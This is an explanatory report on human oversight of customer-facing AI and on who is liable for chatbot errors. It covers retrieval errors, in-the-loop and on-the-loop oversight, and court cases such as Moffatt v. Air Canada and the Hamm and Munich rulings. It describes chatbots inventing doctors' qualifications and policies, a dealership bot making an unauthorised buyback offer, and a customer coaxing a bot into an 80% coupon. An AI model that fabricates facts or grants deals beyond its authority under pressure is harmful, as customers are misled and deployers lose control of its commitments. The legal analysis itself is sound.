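# Human oversight of customer-facing AI and who is responsible for its outputs

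## What is human oversight of customer-facing AI, and who is involved?

Customer-facing AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to deal with a company's customers or produce what they read. It includes chatbots that answer questions about orders, AI agents that issue refunds, and programs that write advertisements and product pages. Human oversight is the work people do to catch and correct these systems' mistakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of that work, defines it more fully as a deliberate, explicitly assigned activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. By this definition, a company has no oversight if employees might notice a wrong answer but nobody is assigned to look for one.

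Most of the newer systems run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they receive. These continuations can be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a refund policy the company never had, is usually called a hallucination. Many wrong answers have more ordinary causes, such as an outdated help page.

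Estimates of how common these systems are vary considerably depending on who is surveyed. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or provide services during the previous year, up from 6.1% two years before. Of those users, 28.2% had chatbots or virtual agents and 19.8% used AI for marketing automation, or about 5% and 4% of all businesses. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, about one in seven had chatbots. For the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI, most commonly in sales and marketing (52% of adopters). Only about a tenth of the businesses sampled responded, but this provided some 117,000 responses.

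Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) gives much higher numbers. Of 3,075 customer service professionals in 13 countries, 85% said their organisation used AI, and 66% said it used AI agents, up from 39% a year earlier. Salesforce sells such agents, and it surveyed only people who work in customer service, four fifths of them at firms with more than 300 employees. The official figures are therefore a better guide to how widely AI is used, but Salesforce's are probably still useful for judging the trend and what customers of large companies can expect.

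### The supply chain behind a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer that sells kitchen appliances wants a chatbot on its help page. It licenses one from a vendor, a software company that sells the same product to hundreds of shops. The vendor has no language model of its own, so it pays for access to one from a model developer, the laboratory that trained the model. The retailer uploads its help articles, writes instructions about tone and permitted topics, connects the chatbot to its order records and switches it on. This makes the retailer the deploying business, the company that puts the system in front of customers.

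A customer asks a retailer's chatbot whether she can still return a $400 coffee machine she bought forty days ago. The chatbot replies that she has sixty days, but the retailer's policy allows only thirty. She pays to post the machine back, and the retailer refuses the refund.

"The model" in the retailer's case is a simplification, because real arrangements have more parts. *Intercom AI Products*, Sher's guide for the legal and security teams of Intercom's customers, lists the outside suppliers behind the company's products, including its support chatbot, Fin. The suppliers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a separate firm for speech, and a single product may use a mixture of models. In a marketing case study, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes Fin as 15 to 20 components, each paired with a language model suited to its task, such as writing the reply or checking it against policy.

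Researchers call such a network of organisations an AI supply chain, in which upstream organisations supply something that downstream ones need. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted links between about 9,700 organisations. Many of these organisations have several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and runs its own chatbot. Because the map is densest around the large developers and public documents leave out private deals, it will tend to miss ordinary licences between retailers and their vendors.

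Oversight depends more on what each party knows than on how many parties there are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about regulated firms such as banks, but its account applies equally well to a shop. The model developer understands its model's limits and known failures but doesn't know how anyone will use it. The vendor adapts the model to a purpose, often with less technical capacity than the developer. The deploying business understands its own customers best but may never learn of weaknesses upstream. This can be because of commercial confidentiality or because the supplier doesn't know it has created a risk. Some risks also arise only when one company's component interacts with another's, so no one could have found them by examining either component alone.

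### How the chatbot produces an answer, and where errors enter

A language model on its own has no reliable knowledge of this retailer's return policy. Vendors address this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes how one commercial product does this. The system first screens the customer's message for things it should not answer and rewrites the message to make searching easier. It then retrieves material from the company's approved content and data. The model uses that material to write an answer, asks the customer to clarify, or acts through a tool, which is a connection to another system such as the order database. Finally, the system checks the draft against the question and the company's content. If a step fails, the product is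 meant to tell the customer that it cannot answer and hand the conversation to a service employee.

The sixty days could have come in at almost any of these points.

The simplest possibility is that the retailer's own documents conflict. Suppose it extended returns to sixty days last Christmas and never took down the article announcing the change. Search then finds two articles that disagree. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that work with company data, treats such conflicts as normal. Its simulated support library holds partial, outdated and conflicting versions of the same guidance, and 12% of the documents concern a similar but different product. This suggests another possibility, that the retailer's articles are correct but the search returns one about the wrong product.

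Errors can also arise when the model writes its answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. The model may answer a question that the documents don't cover, when it should have declined. It may use patterns from its training instead of the retrieved text, in which case the sixty days might reflect another shop's policy. Or it may have the right passage but get a number wrong.

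Instructions are harder to inspect. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, often without the others knowing. If the vendor added a line about keeping customers satisfied, the retailer might never see it.

A system that worked at launch may also stop working well later. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a working support agent whose surroundings change constantly as products are added, articles are retired, search indexes are rebuilt and models are updated. They report that small upstream changes can cause hallucinations, outdated guidance or broken connections to tools. The retailer's chatbot could therefore behave differently within days of being tested, even if the retailer changed nothing.

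The LinkedIn engineers also measured how much good design helps. On 100 past support interactions, each run several times, three basic set-ups produced hallucinated answers 4.8% to 6.2% of the time, and the full system less than 0.1%. But another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels 87% of the time on a separate set of chats, so it is too imprecise to measure such a small rate reliably. Wang and colleagues also counted an answer as hallucinated only if it contained a factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support. A chatbot that accurately repeats the retailer's old Christmas article would get a perfect score. It would probably also pass Intercom's final check, which treats the company's content as the source of truth. Only somebody who knows the current policy can catch this error, and the vendor has no particular reason to know it.

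### Four uses of AI with customers

Companies use these systems in four ways, which leave people in quite different positions.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI drafts a reply and an employee sends it. A service employee at the retailer sees the question about the coffee machine next to a suggested reply, corrects the reply if needed, and presses send. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends this arrangement as an entry point for small and medium-sized companies.

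The customer in the example instead used a chatbot that answers customers directly, with no employee reading the reply before she did. The retailer had some protection because it kept its money until a person looked at the parcel. Nothing similar protected the customer, who had already paid the postage.

An AI agent removes that pause. If the retailer lets the system issue refunds, the same stale article leads straight to a $400 payment. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones of the AI governance company Credo AI interviewed ten practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives about such systems. One concern was that agents can act on misinformation before anyone checks it, sometimes in ways the company cannot undo. Koch and Wellbrock would have agents prepare actions for human approval at first, and settle standard cases alone only once the company has stable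 measurements and a rule for escalating everything unusual. This seems sensible, though they propose it in a position paper, without a field study to support it.

When AI writes marketing text, such as a product page or an advertisement, no customer is waiting for a reply, so the retailer has time to check the text before publishing it. Each error also matters more, because a false claim that the coffee machine's jug is dishwasher-safe reaches every visitor until someone removes it, while a bad chat reply reaches only one customer.

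### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, like the retailer's employee who sends drafted replies. A human is "on the loop" when the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, like a supervisor who watches the chatbot's live conversations and can take one over.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The process can't produce an output without the person in the loop, while the person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. They conclude, contrary to common usage, that only the person on the loop is overseeing anything, so an employee who clicks "approve" on every reply without exercising judgement is not an overseer. Even if one keeps the broader usage, an approval step alone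 doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement.

Each arrangement also has weaknesses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but the slowest service, and when volume is high, reviewers start approving decisions without properly checking them. Monitoring keeps service fast, but people become less vigilant over time. Both are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Some companies involve people even less directly, placing them "over the loop" to set objectives and review overall results. This works at any volume, but people notice harm to an individual customer late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours combining these arrangements according to the stakes. The retailer, for example, might let the chatbot answer customers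 without prior approval while a supervisor monitors it, but require an employee to approve any refund above $100.

The same work calls step-by-step approval of an AI agent impossible by construction. This is true of the many searches and intermediate steps in a long task, which no employee could usefully approve one at a time. But an employee can still review the refund itself, since software can hold the payment until someone has looked at it.

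### Who answers, who could have prevented it, and who pays

Accountability and liability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an outcome and put it right. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The retailer's head of customer service may be accountable for the chatbot, and so have to find out where the sixty days came from and fix it, without personally owing the customer anything. The retailer may also be liable for her loss even if nobody inside it can explain what happened. Elsayed and Jones found practitioners worried about a similar problem, agents running without a clear human owner.

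The customer dealt with the retailer and has probably never heard of the vendor, so she will expect the retailer to answer to her. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger.

Whether the retailer could have prevented the error depends on its cause. If the Christmas article caused the error, the retailer could have prevented it by deleting the page. If the vendor's search returned the wrong article, the vendor was better placed to prevent the error, although the retailer might have caught the fault by testing. Intercom assigns that testing to its customers. Under Sher's guide, they are responsible for the content and instructions they give Fin, even when they start from Intercom's templates, and for validating the result before it goes live. If a new version of the model began to answer questions that the old one declined,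 the change came from the model developer, and the retailer may have had no notice of it.

Reed and colleagues propose that the business using the AI keep primary responsibility, but that regulators also examine what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft funded their research, though the proposal would, if anything, put more responsibility on companies like Microsoft.

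The cost can fall on yet another party. The retailer may refund the customer but recover little from the vendor because a liability cap in their contract limits how much the vendor can owe. Or the customer may decide that the postage is not worth a dispute and pay for the error herself. The party that answers to the customer, the one that could have prevented the error and the one that pays may therefore all be different. A vendor that could repair its search has less reason to do so if it loses nothing when the search fails.

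## Who answers to the customer when a company's AI is wrong?

When a chatbot gives a customer false information, courts have so far mostly held the business that deployed it responsible, regardless of who built it. But there are only a handful of decisions, and the most important ones are not final. A customer who gets an absurdly good offer or discount out of a chatbot may also have no right to keep it.

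### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which does not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent nearly three months corresponding with the airline. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

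Moffatt took the dispute to a body in British Columbia that decides small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the work of a single tribunal member, Christopher Rivers. Moffatt had not named a legal theory, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller fails to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. A claimant has to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

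1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
2. The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. Air Canada was negligent. The airline objected that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers answered that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.
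4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, having no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Commentators often attribute this phrase to the airline, as *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) does, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have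 been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

The award was small. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. (The amounts itemised in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88. Two of the additions are wrong by ten dollars each, both to Moffatt's cost.)

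People now cite the case constantly, often for more than Rivers decided. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions alone. Air Canada said that its tariff, the contract terms on which it carries passengers, protected it, but it never produced the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that Air Canada had not proved a contractual defence, which leaves open whether an airline that produced the relevant terms would have won.

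He also made no finding about generative AI, because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless puts the case under a heading about AI hallucinations. Moffatt's conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older type that returns prewritten answers.

The principle that a company is responsible for everything on its website extends easily to generated text, but the finding of negligence is harder to extend. A company can read a fixed answer before publishing it, but nobody at the company sees a generated answer before the customer does. Reasonable care would therefore mean something like testing and monitoring, and Rivers did not discuss how much of either would have been enough.

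### A chatbot that invented qualifications

In May 2026, a German court dealt with a case about text generated by a chatbot. Aesthetify offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and its managing directors are two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot on its website answered questions and offered appointments. When a user asked whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes and suggested booking an appointment. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The doctors had never completed any specialist training, and the website had never claimed otherwise. The chatbot's answers were therefore hallucinations in the strict sense, whereas the coffee machine retailer's sixty days may have come from an old Christmas article.

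The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter, and the company switched the chatbot off immediately. It then had the chatbot changed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and had a filter added to keep that word out of replies. But it would not sign a binding promise to stop making the claims, or pay the association's €260 in costs, and the association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

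Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it answered. Even assuming that nobody at the company controlled individual answers, the judges held it responsible because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could set the chatbot's limits. The chatbot had been easy to repair, which they took as proof of this control. They also cited a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a program that assembled contracts from users' answers as the conduct of the company behind it.

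Aesthetify also argued that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only Aesthetify's own accurate texts. This defence failed because under German unfair-competition law a business is responsible for the contractors it hires. Whether Aesthetify could recover anything from that firm is a separate question.

Aesthetify's remaining argument was that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that this is not general knowledge, and that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They cited no research for this, and it may become less true as people gain experience with chatbots. It is harder to dispute their other reply, that a company would be unlikely to install a chatbot if customers generally distrusted its answers.

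Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not have to show that Aesthetify had been careless, because the order it sought, to stop a misleading commercial practice, doesn't depend on fault. The judges added that the company would also have lost under a test of reasonable care. People considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. It should therefore have foreseen the question and the risk of an invented answer, and could have installed the filter before launch instead of after the complaint.

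This additional reasoning is probably the most useful part of the judgment for other businesses, because it helps define reasonable care, which Rivers left vague. Few customer questions are more predictable than how long the return period is, so a retailer that never tested its chatbot on returns would struggle to defend itself. A retailer could more easily defend a wrong answer to a question nobody would expect, such as whether the coffee machine works at high altitude. But that defence would only help where liability depends on carelessness. Under the Hamm judges' main reasoning, it makes no difference whether the company could have predicted the question.

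DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the ruling was against the doctors, but the defendant was their company. The doctors still face some personal risk, since a court can fine the company up to €250,000 for each further violation and, if it does not pay, detain its managing directors. No customer received compensation because no customer had sued. The ruling is not final. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as still open in June 2026. The judges did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false reply that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions in this case were neutral.

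DLA Piper had found no comparable American decision by June 2026, although many related lawsuits were pending. California has passed a statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The firm reads the Canadian and German cases as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning that claimants would not have to prove carelessness. That is a fair description of Hamm but not of *Moffatt*, where the claimant did have to prove carelessness.

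### Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, two weeks after the Hamm ruling, the Regional Court of Munich I decided a case brought by two related publishing companies over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and shows with its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam. The resulting overview began with "yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and it based some of these claims on a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

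German law treats search engines leniently for material that other people have written. An operator normally has to act only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, and in LG München I (2026), as German lawyers cite the judgment, the court refused it. The judges gave three main reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements:

- The overviews did more than list results. They answered the question, organised the material under headings of their own and advised readers what to do.
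- Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for what they added.
- The usual justification for leniency did not apply. The internet would be unusable without search engines, but people can search it perfectly well without AI summaries.

The judges were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The linked websites had not made the false claims, so the publishers could not demand that those websites withdraw them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could have stayed up.

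Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew they should not blindly trust AI-generated information. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that it was irrelevant. Under German law, a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, since some people read only the headline. An overview likewise makes a complete statement that people can understand without reading further. The overviews in this case also carried no warning that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them. The judges noted, much as their colleagues in Hamm had, that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

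The ruling has several limits. It is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and it does not award damages. The judges refused to prohibit two of the ten statements the publishers had complained about. They also left open whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after somebody complains, because the publishers had complained, first by email and then through Google's online form. Google responded three weeks later by asking for more information. A company that corrects errors promptly might therefore still be able to argue that it is not liable.

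Google has said it will appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* quotes a spokesperson who called the errors "specific and narrow" and unrelated to how the feature works in general. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force.

Google did better in Berlin a few days later. A perfume maker objected that AI Overviews named its brands while recommending "scent twins", cheaper perfumes with a similar smell, and linked to shops that sold them. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the Regional Court of Berlin II found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. Google sells no perfume, the overviews largely repeated the ordinary search results, and each statement linked to its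 source. The Decoder says the Berlin and Munich courts reached opposite conclusions, but SKW Schwarz thinks the decisions are compatible. That seems right, because the Berlin court applied trademark law to an overview that stayed close to its sources, while the Munich case involved an overview containing fabricated claims.

Neither case involved a company's own customers. The Berlin ruling is unlikely to help a retailer much, because a retailer's chatbot answers questions in the shop's name about the shop's own goods and policies. A customer who asks about returns does not think she is searching other people's websites.

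Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, mentions two earlier German decisions that support the same conclusion as the Munich decision. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted this kind of liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". This is a good prediction, but it is not yet settled law, even in Germany, because the Federal Court of Justice has yet to consider the Hamm case. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier and Sanders reported in June that the case was continuing.

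### When the AI offers a deal

All of these claimants complained that an AI had said something false. A customer may instead want the company to keep a promise, and this affects how much she can recover. For misrepresentation, a court tries to put her in the position she would be in if nobody had misled her, whereas for breach of contract it tries to give her what she would have had if the company had kept the promise.

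The customer with the coffee machine would not have posted it back if the chatbot had told her the truth. A misrepresentation claim would therefore get her the postage, but to get her $400 back, she would need to show that the retailer had made a binding promise to accept returns for sixty days. That would be hard because she had already bought the machine when she asked, and in common-law countries a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return. She would have a much better case if the chatbot had told her about the sixty days before she paid.

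Even a promise made before the sale raises the question of whether the chatbot could bind the company. Lawyers answer this for human representatives by distinguishing actual authority, which is what the company has allowed the representative to do, from apparent authority, which is what the company has led customers to believe the representative may do. A shop assistant with secret instructions never to give discounts can still bind the shop to a modest one, because the shop put the assistant behind the till and customers cannot see the instructions.

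Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should apply the same doctrine to chatbots. A company gives its chatbot a branded window and an official customer service role, and customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. But the doctrine applies only if the customer's belief in the chatbot's authority is reasonable and comes from something the company did. A retailer whose chatbot routinely quotes prices has led customers to believe that the chatbot is authorised to quote them. If the retailer presents the chatbot only as a way to track parcels, a customer has less reason to think it can sell her a coffee machine at half price.

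A court could also skip the question of authority. Rivers and the Hamm judges treated the chatbot as a way for the company to communicate, like a web page. On that view, an offer from the chatbot is the company's offer, and the company needs a reason other than the chatbot's lack of authority to get out of it.

The most likely reason is the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a customer cannot hold a company to a term she knows is an error. In some jurisdictions it is enough that she ought to have known. The best illustration for online sales is the Singapore case *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. In 2003 a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 because of an employee's error. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them and sued when the retailer refused to deliver. They lost because the courts found that they had known the price was a mistake.

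The doctrine does not protect a company from every bad bargain. If the retailer's chatbot offers the $400 coffee machine for $340, a customer can reasonably take this for an ordinary promotion, and the retailer will probably have to honour it. If the chatbot offers the machine for $4, she almost certainly knows there has been a mistake. No fixed percentage separates the two cases. The size of the discount is evidence of what the customer knew, and so is the way she got it.

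### BMW Toronto and the 80% discount

A 2026 dispute at a Canadian car dealership shows how hard the middle cases can be. In May, Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3, which needed major repairs, back to BMW Toronto, where he had bought it used in 2023. After he sent an online inquiry, he received a text message from "Quinn". Harris (2026) reported for the Canadian broadcaster CBC, in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, that Quinn sympathised with his car troubles, asked about the vehicle and made a firm offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it.

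According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he then suggested a slightly higher price, C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed an appointment that day to lock in the deal. Instead, a salesperson called to say that the offer was invalid and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. The salesperson also told Giacomelli that Quinn was a chatbot, which he had not known.

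Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, relays the sales manager's explanation that an employee's miscommunication led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership reinstated its offer of C$27,162.79 after CBC contacted it. No court was involved, although some websites have reported a court ruling and Edelstein's headline uses the word "forced".

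It is unclear whether Giacomelli would have won in court, but apparent authority would probably have been easy to prove. The dealership had given its chatbot a human name and let it negotiate by text, and a customer who believes he is talking to a salesperson will assume that the salesperson is allowed to name a price.

Mistake is harder to decide. The offer was about 36% above the dealership's real maximum, but that was not an absurd price for a five-year-old luxury car whose value the owner may not know precisely. Giacomelli knew that the car needed expensive repairs, and he could see that the offer matched his loan to the cent, which might have suggested a mix-up. But Quinn had presented the match as the point of the deal, with "no money owing, and no cash back", and a dealer could plausibly offer to clear a customer's loan. A court would probably not find that Giacomelli knew about the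 error.

Giacomelli would have had more trouble showing that the two sides had agreed on anything. In contract law, a counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so the offer of C$27,162.79 lapsed when he asked for C$28,000. The chatbot's reply, "sounds reasonable", did not clearly accept the new figure. A lawyer consulted by CBC still thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, because the chatbot had set up a meeting to lock it in. If that is right, the dealership may have owed him the higher price. The dealership settled the matter by deciding to pay the original offer, which left open whether there had been an agreement at C$28,000.

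A British dispute from February 2026, if it happened, is a much easier case. The only source is an anonymous post on a Reddit legal advice forum, which gives only the business's side and which nobody appears to have verified. As Hinojosa retells it, a customer of a small company spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer typed it into the comments field of an order for more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

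On these facts, the customer would probably lose. The chatbot had no permission to give discounts, and an hour of persuasion followed by a code that did not work should have made the customer doubt that it could offer one. The size of the discount also suggests that the customer knew the company had not intended it. This is close to the situation that the Hamm judges left open, where the user helps to produce the wrong answer. But not every customer who haggles forfeits the deal. Giacomelli also haggled, as people normally do over a used car.

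### Should the law treat an AI like an employee?

Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the people or organisations that deploy them. If a company hired writers to produce its summaries, it would be liable for their inaccuracies, and if a human representative signed contracts in its name, it would have to honour them. A company that could escape these duties by switching to software would have a strong incentive to replace careful people with error-prone machines. Hinojosa similarly argues that the business is best placed to prevent the harm, because it chooses the chatbot, sets its limits and can monitor it, while the customer sees only the answer.

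This is a convincing argument about who should answer to the customer, but the comparison with an employee works less well as a legal rule, for two reasons.

An employer's liability for an employee's mistake usually depends on the employee having been careless. A chatbot cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a court has to look for carelessness among the people who selected, tested and supervised it, or apply a rule that does not require carelessness, as in Hamm. Comparing the chatbot to an employee does not settle which of these the court should do.

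The other is that the comparison could help companies. Employers can sometimes avoid liability when an employee acts far outside the job. A company might make the same argument about a chatbot that ignored its instructions, which is when a customer is most likely to need protection. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the company's website, which rules out this defence. Customers are probably better off under his approach than under the one Schneier and Sanders propose, even though all three want the company to pay.

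A chatbot that gives the wrong return period can also mislead everyone who asks until somebody notices, whereas an employee who makes the same mistake misleads only the customers he serves. This difference is a reason for strict rules, but it also strengthens the main objection to them. Liability that looks trivial in *Moffatt* could become a heavy burden for a small business whose chatbot repeats one mistake a thousand times, and such a business may decide not to use AI at all. Hinojosa expects companies to respond by improving accuracy, setting clearer limits and keeping human review. Schneier and Sanders say they are comfortable with the possibility that some AI services will stop being commercially viable.

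For ordinary customer service, the objection doesn't seem very strong. A business can limit its exposure without making the chatbot perfect. If the British post is accurate, an ordering system stopped an 80% discount from going through automatically by refusing an unauthorised code. False information is harder to contain, because no later step in the software checks whether a customer has understood the return policy.

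### What a disclaimer can achieve

Many companies place a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" near the chat window. None of the rulings above tested a clear warning like this. The Munich judges mentioned that Google's overviews had none, which suggests that one might have mattered but does not show that it would have changed the result. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was held liable even though the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, so a general warning about errors will probably do little to protect a company.

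How much a disclaimer helps the company depends on what the customer has to prove. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, she must show that she reasonably relied on the information, and a specific warning could make that harder. If a retailer's chatbot ended every answer about returns with "the return period on your receipt is the one that applies", a customer who ignored her receipt would have a weaker case than Moffatt had against Air Canada. With only a general warning, she would not know which of the chatbot's statements to doubt.

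Disclaimers should work best against unauthorised offers, because apparent authority depends on what the company has led people to believe. If customers are clearly told before they start negotiating that the chatbot cannot agree prices, they have much less reason to believe that it can. Hinojosa objects that standard disclaimers would undermine the reliance that the doctrine exists to protect, particularly when the chatbot speaks in the company's voice as an official service channel. This is a good objection to small print that contradicts how the company uses the chatbot. BMW Toronto, for example, could hardly have relied on a footnote saying that Quinn's prices were not binding while it let Quinn name a price and book an appointment to close the deal. The objection is much weaker when the company states a limit plainly and keeps to it.

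A disclaimer is least useful against claims like those in Hamm and Munich. A consumer association that wants to stop a misleading advertisement does not have to prove that it relied on the advertisement, and a publisher described as a fraud in an AI summary has never agreed to the summary's terms of use. A general warning also leaves the false statement in place.

The judges in both German cases also noticed a commercial difficulty. Companies install chatbots so that customers will accept the chatbot's answers instead of calling an employee. A warning strong enough to make customers check everything would defeat this purpose, and a weaker one would leave them relying on the chatbot much as before. The retailer would do better to tell customers exactly which questions the chatbot cannot answer and hand those to an employee.

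### Whom customers blame

Most customers never take a dispute over postage or a fare to a tribunal, so whether customers blame the company may matter more to it than whether a court would. Experiments suggest that customers often blame the company, though the findings are mixed.

Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who gets the blame for service failures?*, compared failures by service robots with the same failures by human staff. Participants in their two experiments held the robot less responsible than the human, because they thought it had less control over the task. They held the company more responsible when the robot failed. This suggests that people blame a business more when it replaces an employee with a machine, and courts have similarly shifted responsibility towards the business.

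*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight studies in which people generally reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused a harmful error than when a person did. The difference shrank when the algorithm seemed more human, used machine learning, or did a task that was subjective or involved interaction with customers. A modern chatbot usually has most of these features, so its owner should not expect much leniency.

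The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Leo and Huh asked how people divided responsibility between the service provider and the company, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured attitudes towards the brand. Both studies also predate the widespread use of chatbots based on large language models, and people may judge a system that converses fluently more as they would judge a person.

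A more human-like chatbot can also leave angry customers less satisfied and lower their opinion of the company, according to *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022), which combined data from a telecommunications company with experiments. These customers had expected more from the chatbot, so they were more disappointed when it failed. Giacomelli's reaction fits this account. He told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry about having negotiated with a bot, and that if companies replace employees with AI, "they need to be honoring what that AI says".

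## What do laws and regulators require of businesses and their vendors?

Most rules that apply to an ordinary support chatbot require companies to disclose that they use AI and not to mislead customers. Few require a person to check the chatbot's answers. The European Union has detailed rules on human oversight, but they will not apply until December 2027 and cover almost no customer service. Rights to reach a person exist mainly in Europe, for particular decisions, sectors or sizes of company.

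### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

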